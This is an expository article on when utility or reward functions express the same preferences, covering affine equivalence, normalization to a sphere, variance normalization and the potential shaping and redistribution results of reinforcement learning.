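# Utility equivalence classes and uniform measures on normalized reward functions

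## When two utility or reward functions express the same preferences

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to model choice under uncertainty. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, a reward function plays a similar role in a process that unfolds step by step. Infinitely many utility or reward functions express the same goal, much as one temperature has a number in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. Anyone who wants to compare two goals, or to say what share of possible goals has some feature, first has to decide which functions express the same goal.

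### Preferences over lotteries

If an agent prefers C to B and B to A, any three increasing numbers assigned to A, B and C represent that ranking. Numbers that represent only a ranking are ordinal utilities, and their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two lotteries, one with equal chances of options with utilities 2 and 4, and the other with equal chances of options with utilities 0 and 5. The average utilities are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but increases the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison.

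To learn more than how someone ranks outcomes, we have to ask about lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 3/4; if Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4. Each number on the second scale is four times the matching number on the first, plus one.

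The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned this into a theorem in 1944. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. The theorem concerns agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
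- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if some function u on the outcomes represents them, in the sense that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility: the sum, over outcomes, of probability times u. The theorem also has a uniqueness clause, and the rest of the subject grows out of it. The function u is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that another function v represents the same preferences exactly when v = a·u + b for some number b and some a greater than 0. (The encyclopedia's entry has "positive linear transformation" for the same thing; its companion entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational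 Choice*, has "affine", the more exact word.)

Replacing u with a·u + b, where a is positive, preserves the order of all lotteries, because the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. The converse follows from the traveller's example. The probability at which she is indifferent between Bangkok and the mixture is a fact about her preferences, so every function that represents them must put Bangkok's utility at the same fraction of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Once someone has chosen numbers for the worst and best outcomes, the preferences determine the utility of every other outcome.

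For three outcomes, the utility functions (0, 1, 2) and (10, 30, 50) rank every lottery alike, because the second is 20 times the first plus 10. A fair coin toss between the worst and best outcomes has expected utility 1 under the first function and 30 under the second, which in both cases equals the utility of the middle outcome. Under (0, 1, 4), the same coin toss has expected utility 2 and the middle outcome has utility 1, so an agent with this function prefers the coin toss. All three functions rank the outcomes in the same order, but the third expresses different preferences over lotteries because its middle outcome is a quarter of the way up the scale instead of halfway.

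The theorem applies only to agents who satisfy the axioms, and people often do not. In a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, many people prefer a guaranteed $2400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2500, a 66% chance of $2400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2500 to a 34% chance of $2400. These preferences violate independence, so no utility function represents them. Philosophers also dispute whether rationality requires completeness. A space of utility functions therefore leaves out some preferences that real agents have.

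The size of the numbers has no meaning by itself. Two travellers may have identical preferences over every lottery, even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. The same utility function represents both. Multiplying someone's utility function by 100 does not describe a person who cares a hundred times as much.

### Rewards, returns and policies

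Reinforcement learning models its problems as Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts repeatedly in a changing environment. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov decision process by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ (gamma). The reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s') to each transition, where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s'. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

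Running a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ determines how much a future reward is worth now. In tasks with no end, it also keeps the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards, finite. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that without discounting, an agent that keeps receiving reward could have an infinite return. Skalse and colleagues take γ strictly between 0 and 1 and write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. J orders the policies, and a policy with the highest J is optimal.

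A small example has one state and three actions, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so always taking the first, second or third action returns 0, 10 or 20 respectively. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between the first and third actions has an expected return of 10, the same as always taking the second. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 4 instead, the coin-tossing policy has an expected return of 20, while always taking the second action still returns 10.

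Reward functions match the lottery case because a policy is a lottery over trajectories, with the return serving as utility. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number c multiplies every J by c, and adding a constant b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to every J, so neither change affects the ordering of policies. Reward functions also allow changes with no counterpart in the simple lottery case, such as potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the states.

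Reward functions cover a narrower range of goals than utility functions over trajectories. Applied to trajectories, the four axioms guarantee a utility for each whole history, but that utility need not be a sum of single-step rewards. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a reward that depends only on the agent's most immediate experience requires one more axiom. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that if preferences are memoryless, each transition gets a reward and a factor that multiplies the return from then on, and that a stronger constraint is needed to recover the plain cumulative sum. A statement about "most reward functions" therefore excludes goals that only a utility function over trajectories can express.

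### Equivalence classes and the quotient space

An equivalence relation is a relation that behaves like sameness. Everything is related to itself; if x is related to y, then y is related to x; and if x is related to y and y to z, then x is related to z. For example, 3:00 and 15:00 are equivalent under the relation "shows the same time on a twelve-hour clock".

The relation "is a positive affine transformation of" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Taking a = 1 and b = 0 relates u to itself. If v = a·u + b with a > 0, then u = (1/a)·v − b/a, and 1/a is also positive. Applying two positive affine transformations in a row gives another one. If a = 0 were allowed, symmetry would fail, because a non-constant function could be transformed into a constant one but not back.

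The equivalence class of a utility function is the set of all utility functions equivalent to it. The class of (0, 1, 2) contains (10, 30, 50), (−1, 0, 1) and infinitely many others, while (0, 1, 4) belongs to a different class. The quotient space has these classes as its points. With two outcomes it has three points, one for preferring the first outcome, one for preferring the second, and one for indifference. With three outcomes it has infinitely many, because the middle outcome's utility can be any fraction of the way from the lowest utility to the highest.

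Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015), in *Geometry on the Utility Space*, study this quotient for voters and candidates and describe the shape of each class in the original space of utility functions. For three outcomes, that space is three-dimensional, and every class but one is a half-plane that ends at the line of constant functions, where all three outcomes have equal utility. The line itself is the remaining class, total indifference. Without that class, the quotient is shaped like a circle for three outcomes and a sphere for more.

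All of this depends on what "same" means. The reward functions (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 4) in the one-state example have the same optimal policy, which is to always take the third action. They therefore belong to one class if "same" means having the same optimal policies, but not if it means ordering all policies the same way. Neither definition is wrong, but a claim about classes of goals is incomplete unless the writer specifies which one applies.

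### Why ordinary distance misleads

A norm measures the size of a vector, which here is a list of utilities or rewards. It is never negative, and it is zero only for the zero vector. Multiplying a vector by a number c multiplies its norm by the absolute value of c, and the norm of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their norms. For example, the vector (3, 4) has size 5 under the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and size 4 under the norm that takes the largest absolute entry.

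An inner product takes two vectors and returns a number, and it defines lengths and angles. It is symmetric and linear in each vector. The inner product of a nonzero vector with itself is positive, and its square root is the vector's length. The most familiar inner product, the dot product, multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For (1, 1) and (1, −1) it gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the two vectors are perpendicular. Other inner products are equally valid, and two vectors that are perpendicular under one may not be under another that weights the coordinates differently. If the first entry counts three times, the same pair gives 3 − 1 = 2, each vector has length 2, and the angle between them is 60 degrees.

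Skalse and colleagues show that two reward functions can be far apart in Euclidean distance and express the same preferences, or close together and express opposite ones. Let R be (0, 1, 2) in the one-state example. The function 100R is (0, 100, 200), which is about 221 away from R but orders all policies in the same way. The functions 0.001R and −0.001R are only about 0.0045 apart, but they order the policies in opposite ways, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

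This matters in reward learning, where a program infers a reward function from human preferences or demonstrations and researchers want to know how close it came. Measured by Euclidean distance, a program that learned 100R when the true reward was R would score terribly despite getting the preferences exactly right. A program that learned −0.001R when the truth was 0.001R would score very well, although optimizing what it learned leads to the worst possible behaviour. Euclidean distance responds mostly to scale, which carries no information about preferences, so a sensible comparison has to be between equivalence classes.

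### From classes to shares

We need a distance to compare two goals, and a probability measure to say how common a kind of goal is. A probability measure gives each set of points a share between 0 and 1, so that the whole space gets 1 and the shares of sets that don't overlap add up. For example, a fair die gives the even numbers a share of one half. A loaded die has a different probability measure on the same six faces.

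Writers on rational agents sometimes claim that most goals have some property P, for example that an agent with almost any goal would behave in a certain way. Literally, this means that more than half of the equivalence classes have P. Counting the classes cannot show whether this is true, because usually infinitely many have P and infinitely many lack it.

Given three outcomes, let P be the preference for a fair coin toss between the best and the worst over the middle one for certain. The utility function (0, 1, 4) expresses P, but (0, 1, 2) does not. One way to estimate how common P is would be to draw the three utilities independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Given the lowest and highest draws, the third is equally likely to fall anywhere between them, so P holds in exactly half of cases. If the utilities are drawn instead from an exponential distribution, in which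 small values are common and large ones rare, the highest draw tends to be much larger than the other two, and P's share rises to two thirds. Negating those draws lowers it to one third. Each method draws all three utilities independently from the same distribution, yet "most goals favour the gamble" is true for the exponential draws, false for their negatives, and a tie for the uniform draws.

Durand and colleagues met the same difficulty in voting theory, where they wanted a neutral reference distribution over voters' utilities. Infinitely many distributions treat voters as independent and candidates as interchangeable. Picking one function from each class and measuring distances between those functions does not by itself settle which distribution to use, because the distances depend on how the functions are picked. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem determines which functions belong to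 the same class, but it does not assign weights to the classes. A claim about most goals therefore needs a measure from another source, and the question is whether any principle singles one out or the person making the claim has simply chosen it.

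## The space of preferences after centering and scaling

Measuring what share of the equivalence classes has some property requires a way to represent each class, usually by one utility function chosen by a fixed rule. For utilities over a finite list of outcomes, centering and scaling are enough to choose these functions, which form a sphere.

### Centering and scaling

A utility function over m outcomes is a vector u of m numbers. Unless u is constant, its class is a half-plane, as for three outcomes. Changing b in a·u + b moves the vector parallel to the half-plane's edge, while changing a stretches or shrinks u.

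Centering subtracts the mean of u from every entry, so the new entries sum to zero. This removes b, because adding b to every entry of u also raises the mean by b. As a matrix, centering is I − J/m, where I is the identity matrix and J is the m-by-m matrix of ones. For three outcomes, this matrix has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 everywhere else, and it turns (10, 30, 50) into (−20, 0, 20).

Scaling removes a by dividing the centered vector by its Euclidean length. The vector (−20, 0, 20) has length about 28.3, so it becomes (−0.71, 0, 0.71). The function (0, 1, 2) centers to (−1, 0, 1), which has length 1.41, and scales to the same vector. Two functions in the same class always end at the same vector, because a and b have both dropped out. Multiplying a function's final vector by the length and adding back the mean recovers the original function. This is a positive affine transformation,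 so two functions that share a final vector must be in the same class. The final vector is the canonical representative of the class.

A sphere's dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move along its surface, so a circle has dimension 1 and the surface of a globe has dimension 2. Centering reduces the original m dimensions to m − 1, and fixing the length removes one more, so the canonical representatives form a sphere of dimension m − 2. For two outcomes, this sphere is a pair of points, (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), one for each strict preference. For three outcomes it is a circle, and for four it is the surface of a globe.

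### The circle for three outcomes

Two of the three outcomes A, B and C tie at exactly six points on the circle. The third outcome ranks above the tied pair at three of these points, as in (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), and below it at the other three, as in (0.41, 0.41, −0.82). The two kinds of point alternate every 60 degrees and divide the circle into six arcs, one for each strict ranking of the outcomes.

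Take the arc where A is lowest and C highest. At one end A and B tie at the bottom, and at the other B and C tie at the top. In between, B's utility is some fraction t of the way from A's to C's. The function (0, 1, 2), with t = 1/2, is at the middle of the arc. The angle θ from the middle satisfies

tan θ = (2t − 1)/√3,

so (0, 1, 4), with t = 1/4, lies 16.1 degrees from the middle and 13.9 degrees from the end where A and B tie. The angle between any two classes is the arccosine of the dot product of their canonical representatives, and Durand and colleagues use this angle as the distance between them.

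When preferences move past the end of an arc, two neighbouring outcomes swap places in the ranking. The point opposite any class on the circle is the class with every preference reversed and the relative intensities unchanged, so (2, 1, 0) is opposite (0, 1, 2). With four outcomes, the sphere splits into 24 curved triangles, again one for each strict ranking. Two outcomes tie along each edge, and at each corner the four outcomes have only two distinct utilities.

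### Why total indifference has to be left out

A constant vector, which represents total indifference, becomes the zero vector after centering and so cannot be scaled to unit length. Durand and colleagues point out that if total indifference is added back afterwards, for example at the centre of the sphere, no distance on the resulting space can agree with the natural notion of closeness on the quotient space.

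That notion of closeness comes from open sets. A set of classes is open if the utility vectors in those classes form an open set, meaning that each vector has a small ball around it that lies wholly inside the set. If an open set of classes contains total indifference, its vectors include a small ball around the zero vector. For any utility function u, this ball contains a small positive multiple of u, which expresses the same preferences as u. The open set therefore contains every class, so the only open neighbourhood of total indifference is the whole space. No distance can match this notion of closeness, because if indifference were at a distance d > 0 from the class of u, the classes closer than d/2 to indifference would form an open neighbourhood that excluded the class of u.

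Shrinking someone's utilities from u to 0.1u to 0.01u moves them toward zero, which represents indifference among all options, but it doesn't change the person's preferences. Nobody can therefore be nearly indifferent to everything.

Skalse and colleagues keep the zero function and place it at the origin, inside the sphere, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does the same. This works as a convention, but it makes the distance discontinuous, because the straight-line distance from total indifference to every other class is exactly 1, however small the original utilities were. Outside the study of lotteries, *Spherical preferences* (2019) examines a family of preferences over vectors that includes linear ones and ones with an ideal point. That family also becomes a sphere only after total indifference is removed.

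### Other ways to pick a representative

Centering and scaling to length 1 is one rule among many. Another common rule sets the lowest utility to −1 and the highest to 1. For three outcomes, its representatives form six edges of a cube, which Durand and colleagues draw next to the circle. For four outcomes, they form twelve squares, one for each choice of a worst and a best outcome. The squares join into a closed surface like a sphere with corners. A third rule fixes the utility of one chosen outcome at 0 and then scales to length 1.

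All these rules produce the same classes, but the distances between classes depend on the rule, as the example (0, 1, 4) shows. It lies between (0, 1, 2), where B is halfway between the worst and best options, and (0, 0, 1), where B ties with A.

| Rule | (0, 1, 2) becomes | (0, 1, 4) becomes | (0, 0, 1) becomes | From (0, 1, 4) to (0, 1, 2) | From (0, 1, 4) to (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
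| Sum 0, sum of squares 1 | (−0.71, 0, 0.71) | (−0.57, −0.23, 0.79) | (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82) | 16.1° | 13.9° |
| Minimum −1, maximum 1 | (−1, 0, 1) | (−1, −0.5, 1) | (−1, −1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A at 0, sum of squares 1 | (0, 0.45, 0.89) | (0, 0.24, 0.97) | (0, 0, 1) | 12.5° | 14.0° |

The preferences are the same in every row, but (0, 1, 4) is closer to the tie on the centered circle, exactly halfway between the tie and even spacing along the edges of the cube, and closer to even spacing with A fixed at 0.

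Fixing one outcome at 0 also treats the outcomes unequally. With A at 0, the two rankings that put A in the middle take up 90 degrees of the circle each, and the other four take up 45 degrees each. Fixing B instead gives the longer arcs to the two rankings with B in the middle. For three outcomes, the centered circle and the cube edges both give all six rankings the same length, so equal treatment of the outcomes does not decide between these two options. For four or more, Durand and colleagues prove that the round sphere is the only candidate under two assumptions, one of which is symmetry between the outcomes.

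Skalse and colleagues explain their own method by analogy with ordinary utilities, using the rule that fixes one outcome at 0. For a set C of |C| choices, they describe the result as the surface of a "(|C|-1)-dimensional sphere", plus the origin. Here |C| − 1 is the dimension of the space that contains the sphere. The surface itself has dimension |C| − 2, because fixing one utility at 0 leaves |C| − 1 free numbers and fixing the length removes one more dimension. With three choices, the surface is a circle in a plane, as before.

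### Utilities as directions among lotteries

The sphere has so far been a bookkeeping device, but it also has a meaning in terms of choices between lotteries. A lottery over m outcomes is a vector of m probabilities that add up to 1. For three outcomes, the lotteries fill a triangle with the certain outcomes at its corners. For two lotteries L and M, the entries of M − L add up to zero, because any probability that one outcome gains must come from the others. These differences therefore lie in the same flat space as the centered utilities.

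The gain in expected utility from exchanging L for M is the dot product u · (M − L). An agent prefers M exactly when this number is positive, that is, when M − L makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the centered u. We can draw the centered u as the same arrow at every point of the triangle, at right angles to the agent's lines of indifference. It points in the direction in which expected utility rises fastest. For (0, 1, 2), following the arrow moves probability from A to C and leaves B's probability unchanged. For (0, 1, 4), for every 7 points of probability that C gains, A loses 5 and B loses 2.

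Adding a constant to u does not change the arrow's dot product with any change of lottery, and multiplying u by a positive number lengthens the arrow without turning it. Only the arrow's direction represents preferences, and the sphere is the set of all such directions. Durand and colleagues state this formally by treating the utility space as the dual of the space of changes between lotteries (the linear functions on those changes) and counting positive multiples as the same. In this view, the preferences alone determine which changes are improvements, but the fastest improvement also depends on how we measure the length of a change, and the dot product is one way to do that.

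### Adding two utilities

The equivalence classes of two people's utilities do not determine a single sum. Suppose Ann's utilities for A, B and C are (0, 1, 2) and Ben's are (1, 0, 2). Adding the vectors gives (1, 1, 4), where A and B are tied. But (0, 2, 4) represents Ann's preferences equally well, and adding it to Ben's vector gives (1, 2, 6), which ranks B above A. Tripling Ben's vector and adding it to Ann's original one gives (3, 1, 8), which ranks A above B.

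Durand and colleagues therefore define the sum of two classes as the set of classes of all combinations of the two vectors with nonnegative weights. For Ann and Ben, this set is the 60-degree arc between their points on the circle, plus total indifference, which appears when both weights are zero. On a sphere of any dimension, the sum of two classes that are not opposites is the shortest path between them, plus total indifference.

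They prove that this set consists of exactly the preferences that respect whatever the two people agree on. If both consider M at least as good as L, so does everyone in the set. The utilities (0, 1, 1) lie outside the arc, 30 degrees beyond Ann. Ann is indifferent between B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C, while Ben prefers the coin toss. Both therefore consider the coin toss at least as good as B, but an agent with utilities (0, 1, 1) prefers B. The proof uses the arrows from the dual view. The changes each person accepts fill half of the space of changes, and the changes both accept fill the overlap of the two halves. A third agent accepts the whole overlap only if their arrow is a combination of the other two arrows with nonnegative weights.

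Two people with opposite preferences can still share some indifferences. People with utilities (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) are both indifferent between B and C, and between any two lotteries with the same chance of A. The only classes that preserve these agreements are the two people's own and total indifference.

A compromise between Ann and Ben that respects unanimity must lie on the arc, but it can lie anywhere on it. Choosing the midpoint would mean deciding that one unit of Ann's utility counts as much as one unit of Ben's.

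### Why a canonical representative does not compare people

Durand and colleagues warn that giving every class a representative of the same length does not put voters on a common scale. The length of 1 comes from a rule for labelling classes and does not measure how strongly a voter feels. Their example has two voters with representatives (0.00, 0.71, −0.71) and (0.57, 0.22, −0.79). The last entry is lower for the second voter, but this does not mean that the second voter dislikes the third candidate more. If the second candidate replaces the first, one voter gains 0.71 and the other loses 0.35, and these amounts are not comparable either.

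The choice of representative can change a group decision even when each person's preferences over lotteries stay the same. Ann's utilities are (0, 1, 2) as before, and Dan's are (1, 0, 0), so Ann's favourite is C and Dan's is A. Suppose we normalize both people's utilities, add them, and choose the option with the highest total. If we center the utilities and scale them to length 1, C wins with 0.30 against 0.11 for A. If we set each person's lowest utility to 0 and highest to 1, A and C tie at 1. If we fix C at 0 and scale to length 1, A wins with 0.11 against 0 for C.

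Some writers do compare people this way, but they justify it with extra principles. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) studies the rule that rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, which is range normalization, and then adds them. It derives the rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice. Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding an impartiality axiom to John Harsanyi's axioms. Their axiom covers pairs of lotteries on which two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. In both cases the common scale comes from axioms about how a group should decide, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem includes no such axioms.

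### The separate case for variance normalization

The closest thing to an independent argument for centering and scaling comes from work on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. One proposal is to maximize expected choice-worthiness. Each theory gives each option a number for the strength of the reasons for choosing it, and the decision-maker averages these numbers, weighted by how likely each theory is to be true. The units again differ from theory to theory, so the average needs a common scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, look for the scale that gives equally credible theories equal influence on decisions. They favour variance normalization, which gives every theory's numbers the same variance. For a fixed list of equally weighted options, this is the same as centering and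 scaling to a fixed Euclidean length.

They object to range normalization mainly because it gives too much influence to theories that sort options into two groups. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. After range normalization, lying is as bad on the absolutist scale as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one, so the 1% credence is enough to rule out the lie. Variance normalization corrects for this. With 100 options, a theory that puts half of them at the top of its scale and half at the bottom has a range of 2 standard deviations. A theory that puts one at the top, one at the bottom and the other 98 in the middle has a range of about 14.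 Setting their variances equal therefore gives the second theory about seven times the range of the first.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then give two formal arguments. One starts from the fact that a theory which rates every option the same has no influence on a decision. They therefore measure a theory's influence by its vector's distance from the line of constant vectors. With Euclidean distance, this is the length of the centered vector. Summing absolute differences instead leads to equalizing the mean absolute deviation from the median, and taking the largest absolute difference gives range normalization again. They concede that Euclidean distance is "not obviously correct for this space", but argue for it on the grounds that, within this family of distances, it is the only one that treats all directions equally. Using this argument to support the round sphere would be circular, because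 treating all directions equally already assumes the sphere's symmetry.

Their other argument measures influence by what happens when the decision-maker becomes very slightly more confident in a theory. The chance that this reverses the choice between two options is proportional to the difference in choice-worthiness that the theory assigns to them. If the choice is reversed, the gain on the theory's own scale is that same difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and averaging over pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. This is the better of the two arguments because it arrives at squares without starting from Euclidean distance. It still makes assumptions about the decision-maker's prior beliefs, including that shuffling the labels of the options makes no difference. It also counts the size of the gain as part of a theory's influence.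 If we count only the chance of changing the decision, we equalize the mean absolute difference between options instead of the variance.

Both arguments also require a rule for weighting the options, because the mean and variance depend on the weights. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, which is the set of probabilities the decision-maker assigns before seeing any evidence. They also reject normalizing separately within each decision, because this can lead someone to choose B over A, C over B, and then A over C.

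None of this conflicts with Durand and colleagues' warning, because equal say is an added principle of fairness. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare, and they leave open that it may be no more than a reasonable way to decide when no true comparison exists. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on the search for a principled normalization, says the search failed "in a certain sense". In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson objects to variance normalization and other methods that avoid real comparisons between theories. He argues that, over a sequence of choices, such methods can prescribe a course that has lower expected moral value than the opposite course according to every theory in which the decision-maker has any credence.

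## Equivalent reward functions in sequential decision problems

Centering and scaling remove two arbitrary numbers from a utility function, its zero point and its unit, but a reward function can contain thousands. Because a policy's rank depends only on its expected return, shifting reward a step earlier or later, or from one chance outcome to another, can leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

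### Two reward functions, one goal

A world with two states shows how this happens. At each step the agent chooses its next state, and the reward depends only on the move. A reward function is therefore a list of four numbers, (r₁₁, r₁₂, r₂₁, r₂₂), for staying in state 1, moving from 1 to 2, moving from 2 to 1, and staying in state 2. The discount factor is γ = 0.5, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state.

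Compare (0, 0, 0, 1) with (0, 1, −2, 0). The first pays 1 for every step the agent stays in state 2. The second pays 1 for arriving in state 2, nothing for staying there, and charges 2 for leaving. These look like different goals, but the returns of the four simplest policies suggest otherwise:

| Policy | (0, 0, 0, 1), from state 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1), from state 2 | (0, 1, −2, 0), from state 1 | (0, 1, −2, 0), from state 2 |
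|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay put | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to 2 and remain there | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to 1 and remain there | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Always switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

From state 1, the two reward functions give every policy the same return. From state 2, the second gives every policy exactly 2 less than the first. Both functions rank the policies the same way because a policy doesn't affect the starting state. Under the first function, staying in state 2 forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 to an agent already there, and 1 to an agent about to move there. The second function gives that 1 in advance, when the agent arrives, and subtracts 2 if the agent leaves.

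### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this kind of change in 1999. Programmers often add extra rewards to guide a learning program toward its task, and a careless bonus can change what the program learns to do. If we start with the reward function (0, 0, 0, 1) and add a bonus of 4 for moving from state 1 to state 2, the best policy changes from staying in state 2 to switching back and forth forever, collecting the bonus every second step.

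Potential shaping avoids this by reducing the reward for the return trip. We choose a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. With Φ = 0 in state 1 and Φ = 2 in state 2, the four added terms are 0, 1, −2 and −1, so the rewards (0, 0, 0, 1) become (0, 1, −2, 0).

To see why this never changes the ranking, add up the shaping terms along a trajectory, discounting as usual:

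[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, whatever the transition probabilities. J, the average return over starting states, also changes by the same constant for every policy, so the policies keep their order and the optimal ones stay optimal.

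The telescoping sum in this argument shows only that no policy can gain an advantage over another by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the common summary, that going round a loop earns no shaping reward, is too strong, because every step of a loop may carry a positive shaping reward.

Adding a constant c to every reward is an example of shaping when γ < 1. If Φ equals k in every state, the shaping term is γk − k on every transition, so adding c requires k = c/(γ − 1) (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*). In the two-state world, setting Φ to −2 everywhere adds 1 to every reward and 2 to every return, whether or not the agent goes round a loop. If γ = 1, a constant potential adds nothing, so shaping cannot produce a constant shift.

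Some tasks end in a terminal state, which the agent never leaves and where it receives no further reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) requires the potential to be zero there, since otherwise shaping would create rewards after the task was over. A nonzero constant potential breaks this rule, so adding 1 to every reward before the end is not generally a case of shaping. It can change behaviour by giving the agent a reason to delay finishing.

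### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics, where the work done against a force such as gravity depends only on where a path starts and ends. On a hike, for example, the changes in height along any route add up to the difference in height between the end and the start. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the comparison with reward shaping exact by treating states as the nodes of a graph and possible transitions as its edges. The usual gradient of Φ on a graph assigns Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the edge from s to s', and the shaping term differs only in multiplying Φ(s') by the discount factor.

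They also prove the converse, that a bounded reward function consists entirely of shaping if it gives the same return along every infinite trajectory from the same starting state. Let G(s) be the return that all trajectories from s share. Then the reward for moving from s to s' must be G(s) − γG(s'), which is the shaping term for the potential Φ = −G.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a shaping term is the only term we can safely add to every reward function if we know nothing about the environment. Any other term changes the optimal policies for some reward function and some transition probabilities. Their proof allows every action to lead from any state to any other, but a programmer usually knows more about the environment than this. For instance, they may know that an agent in a grid cannot jump across the board, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show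 that there may still be no new shaping terms we can add with such knowledge. Their result requires that whenever two different states can follow a given state, one action can lead to the first and a different action to the second.

### Moving rewards between chance results

S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of a single action, whereas shaping moves it through time. Suppose an agent's attempt to move from state 1 to state 2 succeeds three times in four and otherwise leaves the agent in state 1. One reward function gives 4 for success and 0 for failure, and another gives 2 for success and 6 for failure. Both have an expected reward of 3, so replacing one with the other does not change any policy's expected return.

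S'-redistribution is any change to R(s, a, s') that preserves the average reward over next states for every state and action. It can set the reward for an impossible transition to any number, since that transition contributes nothing to the average.

This redundancy depends on the probability that a move succeeds. If that probability is only one in four, the expected rewards become 1 and 5. A third reward function, which pays 9.5 for success and −16.5 for failure, also has an expected reward of 3 under the original probability, but −10 under the new one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove more generally that if two environments have different transition probabilities for a state and action, S'-redistribution in the first can give that pair any expected reward in the second. A program that learns rewards only up to S'-redistribution in a simulator may therefore have learned nothing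 about the corresponding choices in the real world.

### The policy-ordering theorem

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. The result applies to environments with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable.

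One direction holds because shaping adds a constant to J, S'-redistribution does not change J, and scaling multiplies J by a positive number.

The other direction uses the discounted frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state, which are a form of the policy's occupancy measure. J is the dot product of these frequencies with the expected rewards. Since J is linear in the frequencies, two reward functions that order all policies alike must satisfy J₁ = a·J₂ + b with a > 0, just as two utility functions for the same preferences over lotteries must. Multiplying the second reward function by a, then shaping it with a potential of −b at every starting state, makes the two J's equal. Skalse and Abate then show that reward functions with equal J's differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution. If we count reward functions that differ only by S'-redistribution as one, those that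 share a given J form a space with one dimension fewer than the number of states. Shaping with potentials that average zero over the starting states preserves J and fills a space of that dimension, so it accounts for all the remaining differences.

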